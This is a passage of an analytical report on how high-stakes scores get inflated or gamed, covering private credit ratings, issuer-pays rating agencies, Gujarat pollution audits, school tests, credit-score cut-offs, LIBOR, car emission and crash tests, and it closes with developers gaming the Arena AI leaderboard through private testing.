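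Cox and colleagues also objected to the capital estimate. The study assumed that every private rating was two notches too high, although its strongest evidence came from junk bonds, which make up only about a tenth of insurers' privately rated holdings. Even if the assumption were right, an extra $4 billion would be about 0.5% of the industry's capital. This fairly answers fears of a general insurance crisis, but an industry average doesn't show the effect on the insurers with the most privately rated assets. At some insurers owned by investment firms, such assets make up more than 20% of the rated credit portfolio.

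### How much of the inflation is really about liquidity?

In September 2026, two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago addressed some of these objections in *Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek, 2026). They measured defaults instead of impairments, counting a bond as defaulted when it fell into the NAIC's lowest category. They also separated default risk from liquidity risk, the risk that an investor who needs to sell a bond quickly will have to accept a low price. A rating is supposed to predict only default, so a bond that is hard to sell can pay a high yield without having an inflated rating.

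Life insurers bought privately rated bonds at yields 126 basis points higher than those on similar publicly rated bonds with the same rating. That is about the usual difference in yield between bonds rated A minus and BBB minus, which are three notches apart. If the whole gap reflected hidden default risk, the private ratings would be three notches too high.

The gap measured by defaults was smaller. Privately rated bonds were 0.5 percentage points more likely to default, equivalent to about one notch, and this result was only marginally significant. The difference was 1.3 points, or about three notches, among the safer half of the bonds, with no clear difference among the riskier half. Only 64 privately rated bonds had defaulted, so a few more or fewer defaults could noticeably change these estimates.

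Lower liquidity explained much of the rest. Drexler and Polacek estimate that an insurer selling the industry's whole holding of a bond would have to offer a yield about 47 basis points higher if the bond had a private rating. One notch of default risk added roughly 57 basis points to the yield of bonds rated around BBB. Together these account for 104 of the 126 basis points, but this is a rough calculation. The private rating may itself make a bond harder to sell, because other buyers can't see the rating or don't trust it.

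Drexler and Polacek find more defaults as well as more impairments, which answers KBRA's main objection to the Columbia study. But the average inflation they find is closer to one notch than three. They also find inflation mainly among safer bonds, whereas KBRA reads the Columbia evidence as strongest for junk bonds. If Drexler and Polacek are right, inflation affects a much larger part of insurers' portfolios than KBRA suggests.

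Investors seem to have recognized the risk. Once Drexler and Polacek controlled for a bond's yield, a private rating no longer predicted extra defaults, because the market had already priced in the risk. Similarly, in Opp and colleagues' model, investors know that ratings are inflated and buy the bonds for the regulatory saving. Because the rule treats the rating as accurate, the insurer holds less capital than its policyholders have been led to expect.

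Insurers and investment firms say they use private ratings instead to keep sensitive information confidential. Confidentiality may well matter to them, but it should matter about equally to insurers that gained from the reform and those that lost, and Drexler and Polacek found that the losers increased their use of private ratings more. Among large insurers, the effect was already visible in 2018, a year after the NAIC disclosed the planned charges, peaked in 2021, and had disappeared by 2025. Gschossmann and colleagues also find that the reform encouraged private ratings, but in their study the effect began around the time of the reform and was still growing at the end of 2024.

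### Can the regulator reject a rating?

The NAIC decided in 2024 to let its staff challenge ratings that seem too generous. This power was due to take effect in January 2026. Rosanes, in *KBRA disputes findings of Columbia private-credit risk paper*, reports that the NAIC gained it that month, but KBRA (2026) wrote in June that implementation "has been delayed".

Both are right, because the legal authority began before anyone could use it. Clifford Chance's *NAIC Fall 2025 National Meeting Summary* (2026) says the authority took effect on 1 January 2026, but the computer systems and data-security agreements it needed weren't ready. KBRA's statement shows that the process still wasn't operating in early June. That month, hackers breached the system the NAIC uses to assign its own grades to insurers' investments, and some systems were still offline in late August (Recamara, *NAIC extends private-rating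 deadlines as it recovers from June ShinyHunters breach*, 2026). In September, the NAIC was planning further checks on ratings as part of tighter solvency rules (Rodriguez, *NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules*, 2026).

Even when the process is working, the NAIC won't be able to override a rating on its own. Its staff can challenge a rating only if their own assessment differs by at least three notches. They must then discuss the rating with the insurer and the agency, and the regulator in the insurer's home state makes the final decision. If private ratings are typically one or two notches too high, most of the inflated ones will be too close to the staff's assessment to challenge.

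## Does it matter who pays the rater?

Life insurers pay for their own private ratings and tend to get generous ones, but most critics of the rating agencies worry about the more common arrangement, in which the borrower pays. It is hard to tell how much the payment itself matters, because agencies that charge borrowers also differ from those that charge investors in size, methods and customers. The best evidence comes from cases where the payer or the amount at stake changed but the bonds did not.

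### When Standard & Poor's began to charge borrowers

Moody's started charging bond issuers in 1970. Standard & Poor's kept charging investors until July 1974, so for about four years the two agencies rated the same bonds under different payment models. In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) treated this as a natural experiment. They studied corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978, using Moody's rating of each bond as the baseline for comparison with S&P's.

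While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave the same bonds higher ratings than Standard & Poor's did. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A change in the economy can't easily explain this, since it would have affected both agencies. Nor can the SEC's 1975 rule on brokers' capital, since it made a high rating from either agency more valuable.

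The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, according to a summary by Jiang and colleagues, which is equivalent to moving one bond in five up a whole category. The increase lowered the yield issuers had to offer by roughly 0.1 percentage points, saving the average issuer $51,000 a year, or about $222,000 in 2010 dollars.

Standard & Poor's raised its ratings only on bonds where it had more reason to please the borrower: those likely to bring in higher fees, and those from weaker companies, which had more to gain from a better rating. If the agency had become more optimistic about companies in general, its ratings on other bonds should have risen too.

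### Higher ratings can be more accurate

Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, examined the same switches and reached a more favourable conclusion. When an agency that charged issuers was more optimistic about a company than one that charged investors, the company tended to earn higher profits later. After the agencies began charging issuers, they also predicted defaults more accurately and earlier, relative to agencies that still charged investors. Bonsall attributes this to agencies getting better access to private information through their contracts with issuers.

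Both sets of findings can be true, because ratings can become more accurate for individual companies while becoming too high on average. Suppose 100 companies all look like BBB from their published accounts, but 30 deserve an A, 60 a BBB and 10 a BB. An agency that sees only the accounts gives them all BBB and is wrong about 40.

Now the companies pay the agency and can show it their internal forecasts. The 30 strong companies use their forecasts to show they deserve an A, and they get one. The 10 weak ones withhold theirs and stay at BBB. The agency also gives an A to five large customers that deserve only a BBB. It is now wrong about 15 companies instead of 40, but its ratings, which used to be too low on average, are now too high.

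The disagreement is about how much of the increase reflected better information. Jiang and colleagues' finding about fees suggests favouritism. But a weak company's published accounts may also leave out more of what matters, so private information could have made the most difference there. Comparing defaults would be a good way to find out. If fees bought leniency, companies that paid more should default more often than other companies with the same rating.

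### Selling other services to the borrower

Researchers rarely know how much each company pays its rating agency. One exception is a 2012 study by Butler and Cornaggia, which used fees that some American issuers had disclosed in their bond prospectuses. It found no clear connection between the fee and the rating, but the sample was too small to rule one out.

India has much better data. Since 2010 its securities regulator has required rating agencies to disclose which rated companies also buy other services from them, such as risk management advice, and what share of each company's payments goes to those services. *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest* (Baghai and Becker, 2018) uses these disclosures to study more than 7,000 companies between 2010 and 2015.

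Companies that bought other services from a rating agency had ratings about three notches higher than those that didn't, mostly because highly rated companies were more likely to buy them. About 31% of AAA issuers did, compared with less than 1% of issuers below investment grade. To account for this, Baghai and Becker compared the ratings that different agencies gave the same company in the same year. An agency that also sold the company other services rated it 0.3 notches higher than an agency that didn't. The difference grew with the amount the company paid and was especially large near important cut-offs such as BBB minus.

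Among companies with the same rating, those that bought other services from the agency were more likely to default within a year, and the risk was greater for those that had paid more. This suggests that their higher ratings weren't deserved, although an agency that advises a company may know it better. A closer business relationship can therefore make ratings both higher and less reliable. This doesn't contradict Bonsall, who studied the fee for the rating itself.

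The agencies sold these services through separate subsidiaries, with rules to keep the rating analysts independent. Three of the leading Indian agencies belong wholly or partly to Standard & Poor's, Moody's and Fitch, which have sold similar services elsewhere. In 2001 Fitch's chief executive said the company had considered telling issuers in advance how a planned deal would affect their rating, and had seen the potential conflicts of interest. Fitch began selling that service in 2002.

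### More competition and a stock market listing

Fitch's growth lets researchers study what happens when issuers keep paying but have more agencies to choose from. In the median industry, Fitch provided fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Fitch grew much faster in some industries than in others, and *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) used these differences to measure how Moody's and Standard & Poor's reacted.

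Where Fitch gained market share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings matched bond yields less closely. Standard & Poor's also became worse at predicting defaults. In one estimate, companies it rated as junk were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade companies to default within three years when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was high.

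Financial ratios from companies' accounts predicted defaults just as well in the industries where Fitch did best as they did elsewhere. The problem therefore seems to have been the ratings, rather than defaults being harder to predict in those industries. Becker and Milbourn's preferred explanation is that competition made a good reputation less valuable. In the earlier example, inflating ratings had an expected cost of $25 million because the agency might lose its ordinary business. If a competitor had already taken 40% of that business, the expected cost would fall to $15 million, and the agency would have less reason to be careful.

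Some evidence points the other way. Becker and Milbourn cite a 2003 study by Covitz and Harrison, which found that concern for reputation outweighed conflicts of interest at Moody's and Standard & Poor's. Its data covered 1997 to 2002, when Fitch was only starting to gain a substantial share in many industries.

Moody's also came under a different kind of pressure when its owner, Dun & Bradstreet, spun it off as a separate listed company in October 2000, partly to give senior managers shares and options. *Did Going Public Impair Moody's Credit Ratings?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2012) compares Moody's ratings of new corporate bonds with those of Standard & Poor's, whose ownership hadn't changed. On average, Moody's was 0.30 notches stricter than Standard & Poor's between 1995 and 1999, and 0.29 notches more lenient between 2001 and 2005. Standard & Poor's ratings showed no clear change.

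The shift was larger for big issuers, which bring in the most fees. A former compliance chief at Moody's told the official inquiry into the financial crisis that a senior manager had asked, "How much revenue did Compliance bring in this quarter?" and then answered, "Nothing." Moody's chief executive told the same inquiry that he had seen no particular difference in culture after the listing.

Kedia and colleagues' paper was a first draft and covers only one listing. It doesn't show that Moody's ratings became less accurate, since the earlier ones may have been too strict. But issuers had been paying for ratings all along in both this case and Fitch's, so the payment model alone can't explain why the ratings changed.

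### When investors pay

*Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compares the corporate bond ratings of Egan-Jones, which investors pay, with those of the three large agencies, which issuers pay. Standard & Poor's was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones. Fitch was more lenient, and its accuracy was similar or lower. If money from issuers were the main problem, Egan-Jones should have been stricter and more accurate than both.

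The agencies differed more clearly in how they changed their ratings. Egan-Jones updated its ratings more often and made fewer sudden downgrades of several notches, but it was also more likely to reverse a change.

Investors have their own reasons to want an inaccurate rating. An investor who owns a bond gains when its rating rises, while one who has bet that its price will fall gains from a downgrade. In 2013 the SEC sanctioned Egan-Jones for falsely stating that it didn't know which positions its customers held. The SEC found that Egan-Jones staff knew about some of them, and that in at least three cases the information had reached the company's founder, who was also its main analyst.

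Tang, Peytcheva and Li, in *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest*, tested whether knowing a client's investment position in a company could affect the company's rating. They asked graduate business students to act as analysts, gave them the output of a rating model, and told them an important client's position. The students gave higher ratings when the client would gain from a price rise and lower ratings when the client would gain from a fall. The bias was smaller when the company's other investors were sophisticated and so more likely to notice it. The students had no real client to lose, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size.

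Taking away the fee may also leave an agency that isn't good at its job. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, points out that banks had almost stopped creating risky mortgage securities by late 2007, so Standard & Poor's had few new fees to win by rating them generously. But in July 2008 it still gave investment-grade ratings to 39 of 257 mortgage bonds that the bank UBS expected to lose their entire value, and all 257 later did.

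Lucas concludes that years of easy income had left the agency without the necessary skills. That is possible, but an agency may also put off a downgrade because it doesn't want to admit a mistake or because it hopes to sell ratings of other products to the same banks.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on how to pay an evaluator comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants likely to pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator.

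As safeguards, the system limited audit firms to three years in a row with the same plant and let the regulator bar firms that filed false reports. But plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). The average price was about 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost around 40,000. At those prices, auditors often can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

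Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants over two years. They chose about half of the plants at random and made three changes for them, while the rest kept the old system:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
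2. The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover a real audit and leave a modest profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements.

In the second year, the researchers also linked pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

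Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also checked plants under the old system. The auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles such as soot, but 59% of the colleges' readings were above it. Of the auditors' readings, 73% were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. Such bunching is to be expected when a cut-off decides who gets into trouble, and here it came from made-up readings rather than plants that had only just met the standard.

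Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, though suspiciously many readings still fell just below the limit. Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest firms.

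The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network that supported the work, gives the reduction as 28%. The size of the reduction is uncertain because a few plants under the old system had extremely high readings. Limiting their influence lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

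Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator usually reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest report. A plant slightly over the limit often risked only a warning.

Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each change contributed, because the plants in the new system got all of them and the sample was too small to test them separately. The changes also depended on one another. If nobody had checked the work, an auditor could have pocketed a higher fee without doing a better job. With checks alone, plants could still have hired auditors known for leniency. A randomly assigned auditor couldn't have done the work properly if the fee didn't cover the cost of the measurements.

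The accuracy bonus may have had its own effect. When it began, auditors under the new system reported about 0.26 standard deviations more pollution, after allowing for existing trends. But the researchers introduced the bonus for all of these auditors at once, so something else may have changed at the same time. The experiment is therefore good evidence for the effect of the whole package, but much weaker evidence that plants corrupted the audits simply by paying for them.

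Under Gujarat's later reform, plants still pay for their audits but no longer choose their auditors. J-PAL reports that since 2015, software has randomly assigned auditors to plants across the state, and the plants have paid a fixed fee. A plant therefore can't hire a more lenient auditor or offer more money for a better result.

### When payment by the rated party does harm

The power to choose the rater seems to matter more than who pays. A borrower that can switch agencies can pressure its current one, and so can an investor who pays for ratings. Assigning raters at random removes that pressure even if the rated party still pays.

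The pressure also grows with how much future business the payer can offer. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, which compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that charged issuers and one that charged investors. The gap between the two agencies' ratings was wider where the issuer-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake. Moody's treatment of large issuers and the Indian agencies' treatment of their consulting customers fit the same pattern.

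How quickly someone can catch a mistake also matters. Becker and Milbourn note that agencies first rate many corporate bonds 10 or 20 years before the bonds mature, so an inflated rating may go undetected for a long time. They cite another study, which found that competition had good effects among share analysts, who make short-term forecasts and whom investors pay indirectly. Competition can even help among rating agencies. When Standard & Poor's began to rate insurance companies, which had mainly relied on one agency, the ratings became more informative.

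Payment does more harm when the payer can hide a bad result. Cole and Cooley, in *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, show in a theoretical model that charging issuers for ratings can work efficiently if issuers can be forced to disclose them. Without disclosure, the published ratings become less informative. When investors are charged instead but can get the ratings for free, agencies collect too little information. Cheap photocopying was making free access easier when the large agencies switched to charging issuers.

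The issuer-pays model did much less damage to corporate bond ratings than to ratings of mortgage products, perhaps partly because a company can't stop an agency from rating its bonds. Moody's and Standard & Poor's rate almost every corporate bond sold to the American public and publish the rating even if the issuer refuses to pay. They can do this because public companies have to disclose so much about their finances. A bank selling a mortgage product could prevent an unwanted rating by withholding the information the agency needed. An AI developer that pays for a private evaluation would have a similar advantage if its contract let it keep a poor result secret.

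## What happened to other scores that came to carry high stakes?

Credit ratings might be a special case, since a few companies sell them, usually to the borrowers they rate. School tests, consumer credit scores, interest rate benchmarks, car emission tests and crash tests also came to carry high stakes, but under different arrangements.

### School tests

American states test pupils to find out what they have learned. From the 1990s many states also rewarded or punished schools for the results, and the federal No Child Left Behind Act, passed in 2001, extended the penalties to the whole country. According to *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* (Ho and Polikoff, 2025), the law required schools to raise the share of pupils rated proficient in reading and mathematics to 100% by 2014. A school that kept missing its yearly targets had to let pupils transfer, then offer tutoring, and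 could eventually be closed or taken over by the state.

One way to detect inflated scores is to give pupils a second test, on the same subject, that their teachers haven't prepared them for. Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) did this in a large, poor, unnamed urban district for *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*. The district had replaced its commercial test after 1986. In the new test's first year, the typical school's third-grade mathematics score fell by about half a school year, then recovered.

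In 1990 the researchers gave the old test to 840 pupils in 36 schools. In mathematics, the typical school scored about six school months lower on it than on the district's current test, and four months lower than it had in 1986, when the old test still counted. To check whether pupils had tried less hard because the test had no consequences, the researchers gave another group a different version of the current test. Those pupils scored almost the same as they had on the official one, so the gap was probably due to teaching aimed at one test. In reading, though, the typical school did about equally well on both tests in 1990.

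*Source of Lake Wobegon*, an article critical of this research, calls the evidence "less than abundant" and objects that both the district and its tests are unidentified. Evidence from Texas avoids that problem. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared the state's test with a federal one that had no consequences for schools. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test, depending on the pupils' ethnic group, but by only about 0.13 to 0.15 on the federal one. The two tests cover somewhat different skills, so the gains didn't have to match exactly, but a difference this large suggests that the state scores were considerably inflated. Texan pupils still improved on the federal test, and in fourth-grade mathematics they improved more than the country as a whole.

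Some teachers cheated. In 1996 Chicago began to put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached the national norm in reading, and to hold back pupils in certain grades who missed a minimum score. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for classes whose scores jumped one year and fell back the next, and whose answer sheets had suspicious patterns, such as many pupils giving identical answers to a run of difficult questions. They found serious cheating by teachers or administrators in at least 4% to 5% of elementary classrooms each year. Cheating rose sharply after the new policies in low-scoring classes, which were most at risk from them, but not in other classes.

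In 2002 the school system let Jacob and Levitt check their method by retesting more than 100 classrooms under supervision. The classes they suspected most had gained 28.8 points in reading over the previous year, about twice the city average. On the retest a few weeks later, their gain was only 12.6 points. Classes with large gains but no suspicious answers had gained 20.6 points, and kept all of it on the retest.

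Cheating accounted for no more than 10% of Chicago's test score gains, according to the Chicago Reporter, which was describing an earlier version of the estimates. The rest could have come from better teaching, narrow preparation for the test, or both.

Manipulation was more widespread in New York's high school exit exams, the Regents Examinations, because teachers marked the exams of pupils at their own school. Dee, Dobbie and colleagues estimate in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* that between 2004 and 2010 teachers in New York City raised more than 40% of the scores that would otherwise have fallen just below a pass mark. When the state told schools in 2011 to stop re-marking near misses, manipulation fell by about 80%. It disappeared in 2012, when teachers from other schools began marking the exams.

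A cut-off should produce this kind of bunching, but Dee and colleagues doubt that penalties for schools or bonuses for teachers caused it. They think teachers mainly wanted to help their pupils. An inflated score raised a pupil's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points. But it lowered the chance of meeting the requirements for a more advanced diploma by about 10 points, apparently because some pupils moved on without having learned the basics.

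High stakes also produced some real learning. A US National Research Council committee reviewed studies that used low-stakes tests, which are less prone to inflation. The committee found that incentives for schools raised achievement by about 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 53rd, according to *Do High-Stakes Tests Improve Learning?* in Issues in Science and Technology.

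The penalties weakened before anyone had solved score inflation. Ho and Polikoff describe an example school with 100 pupils, 50 of them proficient, and a target of 75% proficient. Under an exception for improving schools, it needed only five more proficient pupils, and California's allowance for statistical error cut that to two. The federal government began to waive parts of the law in 2011. A new law in 2015 limited the penalties mainly to the lowest-scoring 5% of schools and to high schools with low graduation rates.

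### The credit score of 620

The FICO score, the most common American credit score, runs from 300 to 850 and estimates how likely a person is to fall behind on their debts. According to The New Republic's *Maybe Securitization Didn't Cause the Crisis*, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, published research in the 1990s that linked about half of defaults to borrowers with scores below 620. The industry adopted 620 as a rule of thumb. A borrower with 621 is barely safer than one with 619, but lenders made far more loans just above the line than just below it.

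In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (2010), Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues used this jump to study securitisation, the pooling of loans for sale to investors. They argued that investors were more willing to buy risky "subprime" loans with scores of 620 or more. A lender that expected to sell a loan had less reason to check whether the borrower's job was secure or their stated income plausible. Loans just above the line defaulted about 10% to 25% more often than those just below it, even though their higher scores implied slightly lower risk.

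Credit scores had predicted defaults among borrowers whom lenders also investigated in other ways. Once lenders relied on the scores and investigated less, a score of 621 no longer indicated the same risk of default, even if no one had falsified it.

Bubb and Kaufman (2014), in *Securitization and moral hazard*, argue that securitisation wasn't the cause. They trace the cut-off to guidelines that told lenders how to assess applicants, not to rules for the investors who bought the loans. If lenders screen applicants below 620 more carefully, they will reject more of the weak ones, and the loans they do make will default less. This would produce the same pattern even if lenders kept every loan. Bubb and Kaufman also found cut-offs where lenders changed their screening even though the chance of selling the loan stayed the same.

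According to Bubb and Kaufman (2011), Keys and colleagues replied that this analysis mixed loans sold to private investors with loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. They also argued that the 620 rule applied only to "low-documentation" loans, for which borrowers provided little proof of income. In *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, Keys, Seru and Vig (2012) again found an effect on low-documentation subprime loans, and found that lenders had become less careful about information they didn't report to investors.

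Both camps accept that lenders screened borrowers differently on either side of a credit score of 620, but they disagree about why. The collapse of the subprime market in 2007 ended most of this lending. Since 2014, US rules have required most mortgage lenders to check that borrowers can afford to repay. Fannie Mae still used 620 as a minimum score for most of its loans until November 2025.

### LIBOR

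The London Interbank Offered Rate, or LIBOR, was supposed to measure what large banks paid to borrow from one another. Every working day, each bank on a panel stated the rate at which it thought it could borrow. The administrator discarded the highest and lowest quarters of the answers and averaged the rest. Lenders and traders used the result to set the interest on mortgages, company loans and derivatives worth more than $300 trillion.

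The panel banks traded many of those derivatives, so their own answers affected how much money they made or lost. Suppose the panel has 16 banks and LIBOR is the average of the middle eight answers. If one of those eight banks lowers its answer by 0.04 percentage points and stays in the middle group, LIBOR falls by 0.005 points. On $50 billion of contracts, that small change is still worth $625,000 over three months.

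When the British regulator fined Barclays in 2012, it listed at least 173 requests from traders to the staff who submitted the bank's US dollar rates. Some traders also coordinated with other banks. During the financial crisis, banks had another reason to submit false rates. Each bank's rate was public, and a high one suggested that other banks were afraid to lend to it, so Barclays managers told staff to submit lower rates.

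No one can say exactly how large the total distortion was, because there was often no true rate to compare with LIBOR. In 2017 the head of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority said that, for one version of the rate, the panel banks had made only 15 relevant loans in 2016, yet they submitted an estimate every working day. Honest estimates could differ widely, so dishonesty was hard to prove. Banks paid about $9 billion in fines, but in 2025 the UK Supreme Court quashed the conviction of Tom Hayes, the best-known trader in the scandal, because the judge had misdirected the jury.

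Regulators first tried to repair LIBOR with closer supervision and a new administrator. They then phased it out, and the last bank panel, for US dollars, closed in June 2023. LIBOR's main American replacement, the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), is calculated from actual overnight loans worth well over $1 trillion a day. To move it, a trader would have to make a huge number of loans at a bad price.

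However, SOFR measures something slightly different from LIBOR. It is based on loans secured by US government bonds, so it reflects almost none of the risk that a bank will fail. In a banking panic LIBOR tended to rise, while SOFR may fall. Regulators gave up some of what LIBOR was meant to measure in exchange for a rate that is much harder to manipulate.

### Car emission tests

European regulators measure a car's emissions on rollers in a laboratory, so that every model is tested under the same conditions. The official carbon dioxide figure came to determine car taxes in many countries, and from 2009 an EU law limited each manufacturer's average, with fines for exceeding the limit. Carbon dioxide emissions are proportional to fuel use, so drivers' fuel records provide a second measurement of them.

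The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, found that new cars in 2001 used about 8% more fuel on the road than in the official test. By 2017, the gap had grown to about 40%. Much of that growth came from methods that the rules allowed or failed to prevent, such as testing the lightest version of a car with overinflated tyres. Manufacturers could also declare a figure up to 4% below the measured one. They chose and paid the test laboratory and could seek approval in any EU country, so they could shop around much as bond issuers did.

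Volkswagen went further by installing software that recognised when a car was being tested and fully activated the controls on nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases, only during the test. In 2015 the company admitted that about 11 million diesel cars contained the software. On American roads, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the gap between test and road emissions by driving cars with portable measuring equipment.

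A longer and more realistic laboratory test took effect in 2017. The research council estimated that the gap between official and actual fuel use fell to about 8% for cars sold in 2018 but grew again to about 14% by 2022. European Commission data from fuel meters inside cars registered in 2021 showed a gap of about 20% for petrol and diesel models. Plug-in hybrids emitted around three and a half times their official figure, mainly because that figure was based on drivers charging them much more often than they did.

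For a short time, manufacturers had a reason to report high CO2 emissions. The EU planned to set its later targets as percentage cuts from each manufacturer's 2021 average, so a higher average would give a looser target. A 15% cut from 120 grams per kilometre allows 102 grams, while the same cut from 115 allows just under 98. In 2018 the Commission found that manufacturers were declaring emissions on the new test about 4.5% higher, on average, than they had measured, and it changed the rules to use the measured values instead.

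Nitrogen oxide emissions improved more lastingly. Since 2017, new models have also had to pass a test on ordinary roads with portable equipment, and nitrogen oxide emissions from new diesel cars have fallen sharply. Carbon dioxide has no such road limit, so manufacturers still benefit when their cars emit less in the laboratory than on the road.

### Crash tests

Three American insurance associations founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in 1959, and insurers still fund it. In *The Case for Prioritizing the Creation of an AI Benchmarking Consortium*, which proposes a similar body for AI, Frazier (2023) credits the institute's steady funding with keeping it independent. Since 1995 the institute has crash-tested new cars, which it usually buys from dealers, and rated them good, acceptable, marginal or poor. Car buyers use the ratings and manufacturers advertise them, but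 no law requires a car to earn a good one.

IIHS's crash-test ratings predict driver deaths. *Vehicles that earn good side-impact ratings have lower driver death risk* (IIHS, 2011) reports that drivers of cars rated good in the side test were 70% less likely to die in a left-side crash than drivers of cars rated poor, after allowing for the driver's age and sex and the car's type and weight. The effect was smaller for the "small overlap" test, in which only the front corner of the car hits a barrier. *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (IIHS, 2023) reports a 12% lower risk of death in frontal crashes. That figure probably understates the benefit, because the data included every kind of frontal crash.

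The institute did these studies of its own ratings. Careful people may also prefer cars with good ratings, which would make the cars look safer than they are. But the small overlap study compared deaths only among drivers who had crashed, so the crashes that careful drivers avoided didn't make the cars look safer.

Car manufacturers still designed for the test. In 2012, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) introduced the small overlap crash test, which hit only the driver's side. Mueller and Nolan (2016), in *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses*, then tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good ratings. Only one would have earned a good rating on that side, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016). Three would have been rated acceptable, two marginal, and one, the Toyota RAV4, poor. The barrier pushed up to 13 inches further into the RAV4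 on the passenger's side than on the driver's, and the passenger door came open.

Two of the SUVs had visibly different structures on the two sides. Others looked symmetrical but performed differently on each side, so inspecting them wouldn't have been enough to find the difference. The institute's research chief said that it had encouraged manufacturers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more cars quickly, which makes the result look less like cheating. But passengers in a car with a good rating could easily have assumed that it applied to them too.

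The institute also ran its older "moderate overlap" test on the passenger's side of two of the SUVs, including the RAV4, and both did well. Countries that drive on the left use a version of that test on the other side of the car, so manufacturers selling worldwide had a reason to strengthen both sides. But no one else ran the small overlap test. The institute began rating the passenger's side in 2017, and by 2023 virtually every car it tested was rated good on both sides.

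As its tests became saturated, the institute made the side test more severe in 2021 and added a back-seat dummy to the moderate overlap test in 2022. It dropped its roof test the same year because federal standards had become similar. IIHS (2026) estimates that improvements made in response to its original tests saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024. The institute assumed that the share of cars rated good would not have risen without the tests, so its estimate includes lives saved by improvements that manufacturers might have made anyway.

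### Why some scores held up better

Taking the measurement away from people who gain from the result stopped outright falsification. New York moved the marking to other schools, and regulators replaced the banks' estimates with real transactions. Independent measurement doesn't stop people from preparing narrowly for a test, as in Koretz and colleagues' study, where the pupils' scores were honest but their teachers knew the test too well.

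As in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, narrow preparation does less harm when it also improves what people care about. A manufacturer that strengthens a car's frame to pass a crash test protects the driver in a real crash of the same kind, though this benefit was limited to the side of the car that the institute hit. Overinflating the tyres for an emissions test, by contrast, does not make the air cleaner.

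The systems that worked better also had a second measurement that the people being scored couldn't easily influence. The institute could compare its ratings with deaths, and portable equipment exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating. But a second measurement helps only if someone acts on it. Drivers' fuel records had shown a growing gap between official and actual fuel use for more than a decade before Europe replaced its laboratory test. Governments could collect car taxes and manufacturers could meet their targets using the official figures, so neither had much reason to replace the test sooner. Insurers, by contrast, have a reason to fund a harder test because they pay when people are hurt in cars with misleadingly good ratings.

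## Have AI benchmark scores been gamed, and do they still track capability?

Second measurements exposed both the inflated test scores in Texas and Volkswagen's emissions software. Researchers now check AI models' scores the same way, by rewording test questions, rerunning developers' tests and comparing benchmarks with one another. They have found clear cases of gaming, but also that most scores rise mainly because the models are getting better.

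### Private tests on Arena

The best-documented case concerns Arena, formerly LMArena, a leaderboard that ranks models by votes between two anonymous answers. In April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study of about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models. It found that Arena had let a few companies test unreleased models privately and publish only the results they liked. Meta privately tested 27 variants in the months before it released Llama 4.

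To test how much luck affects the ranking, the researchers entered two identical copies of a model under different names. The copies finished 17 points apart, with four other models between them. On Arena's scale, a model with a 17-point lead should win about 52% of its contests with the other, so a tiny difference in votes was enough to change the model's rank by several places.

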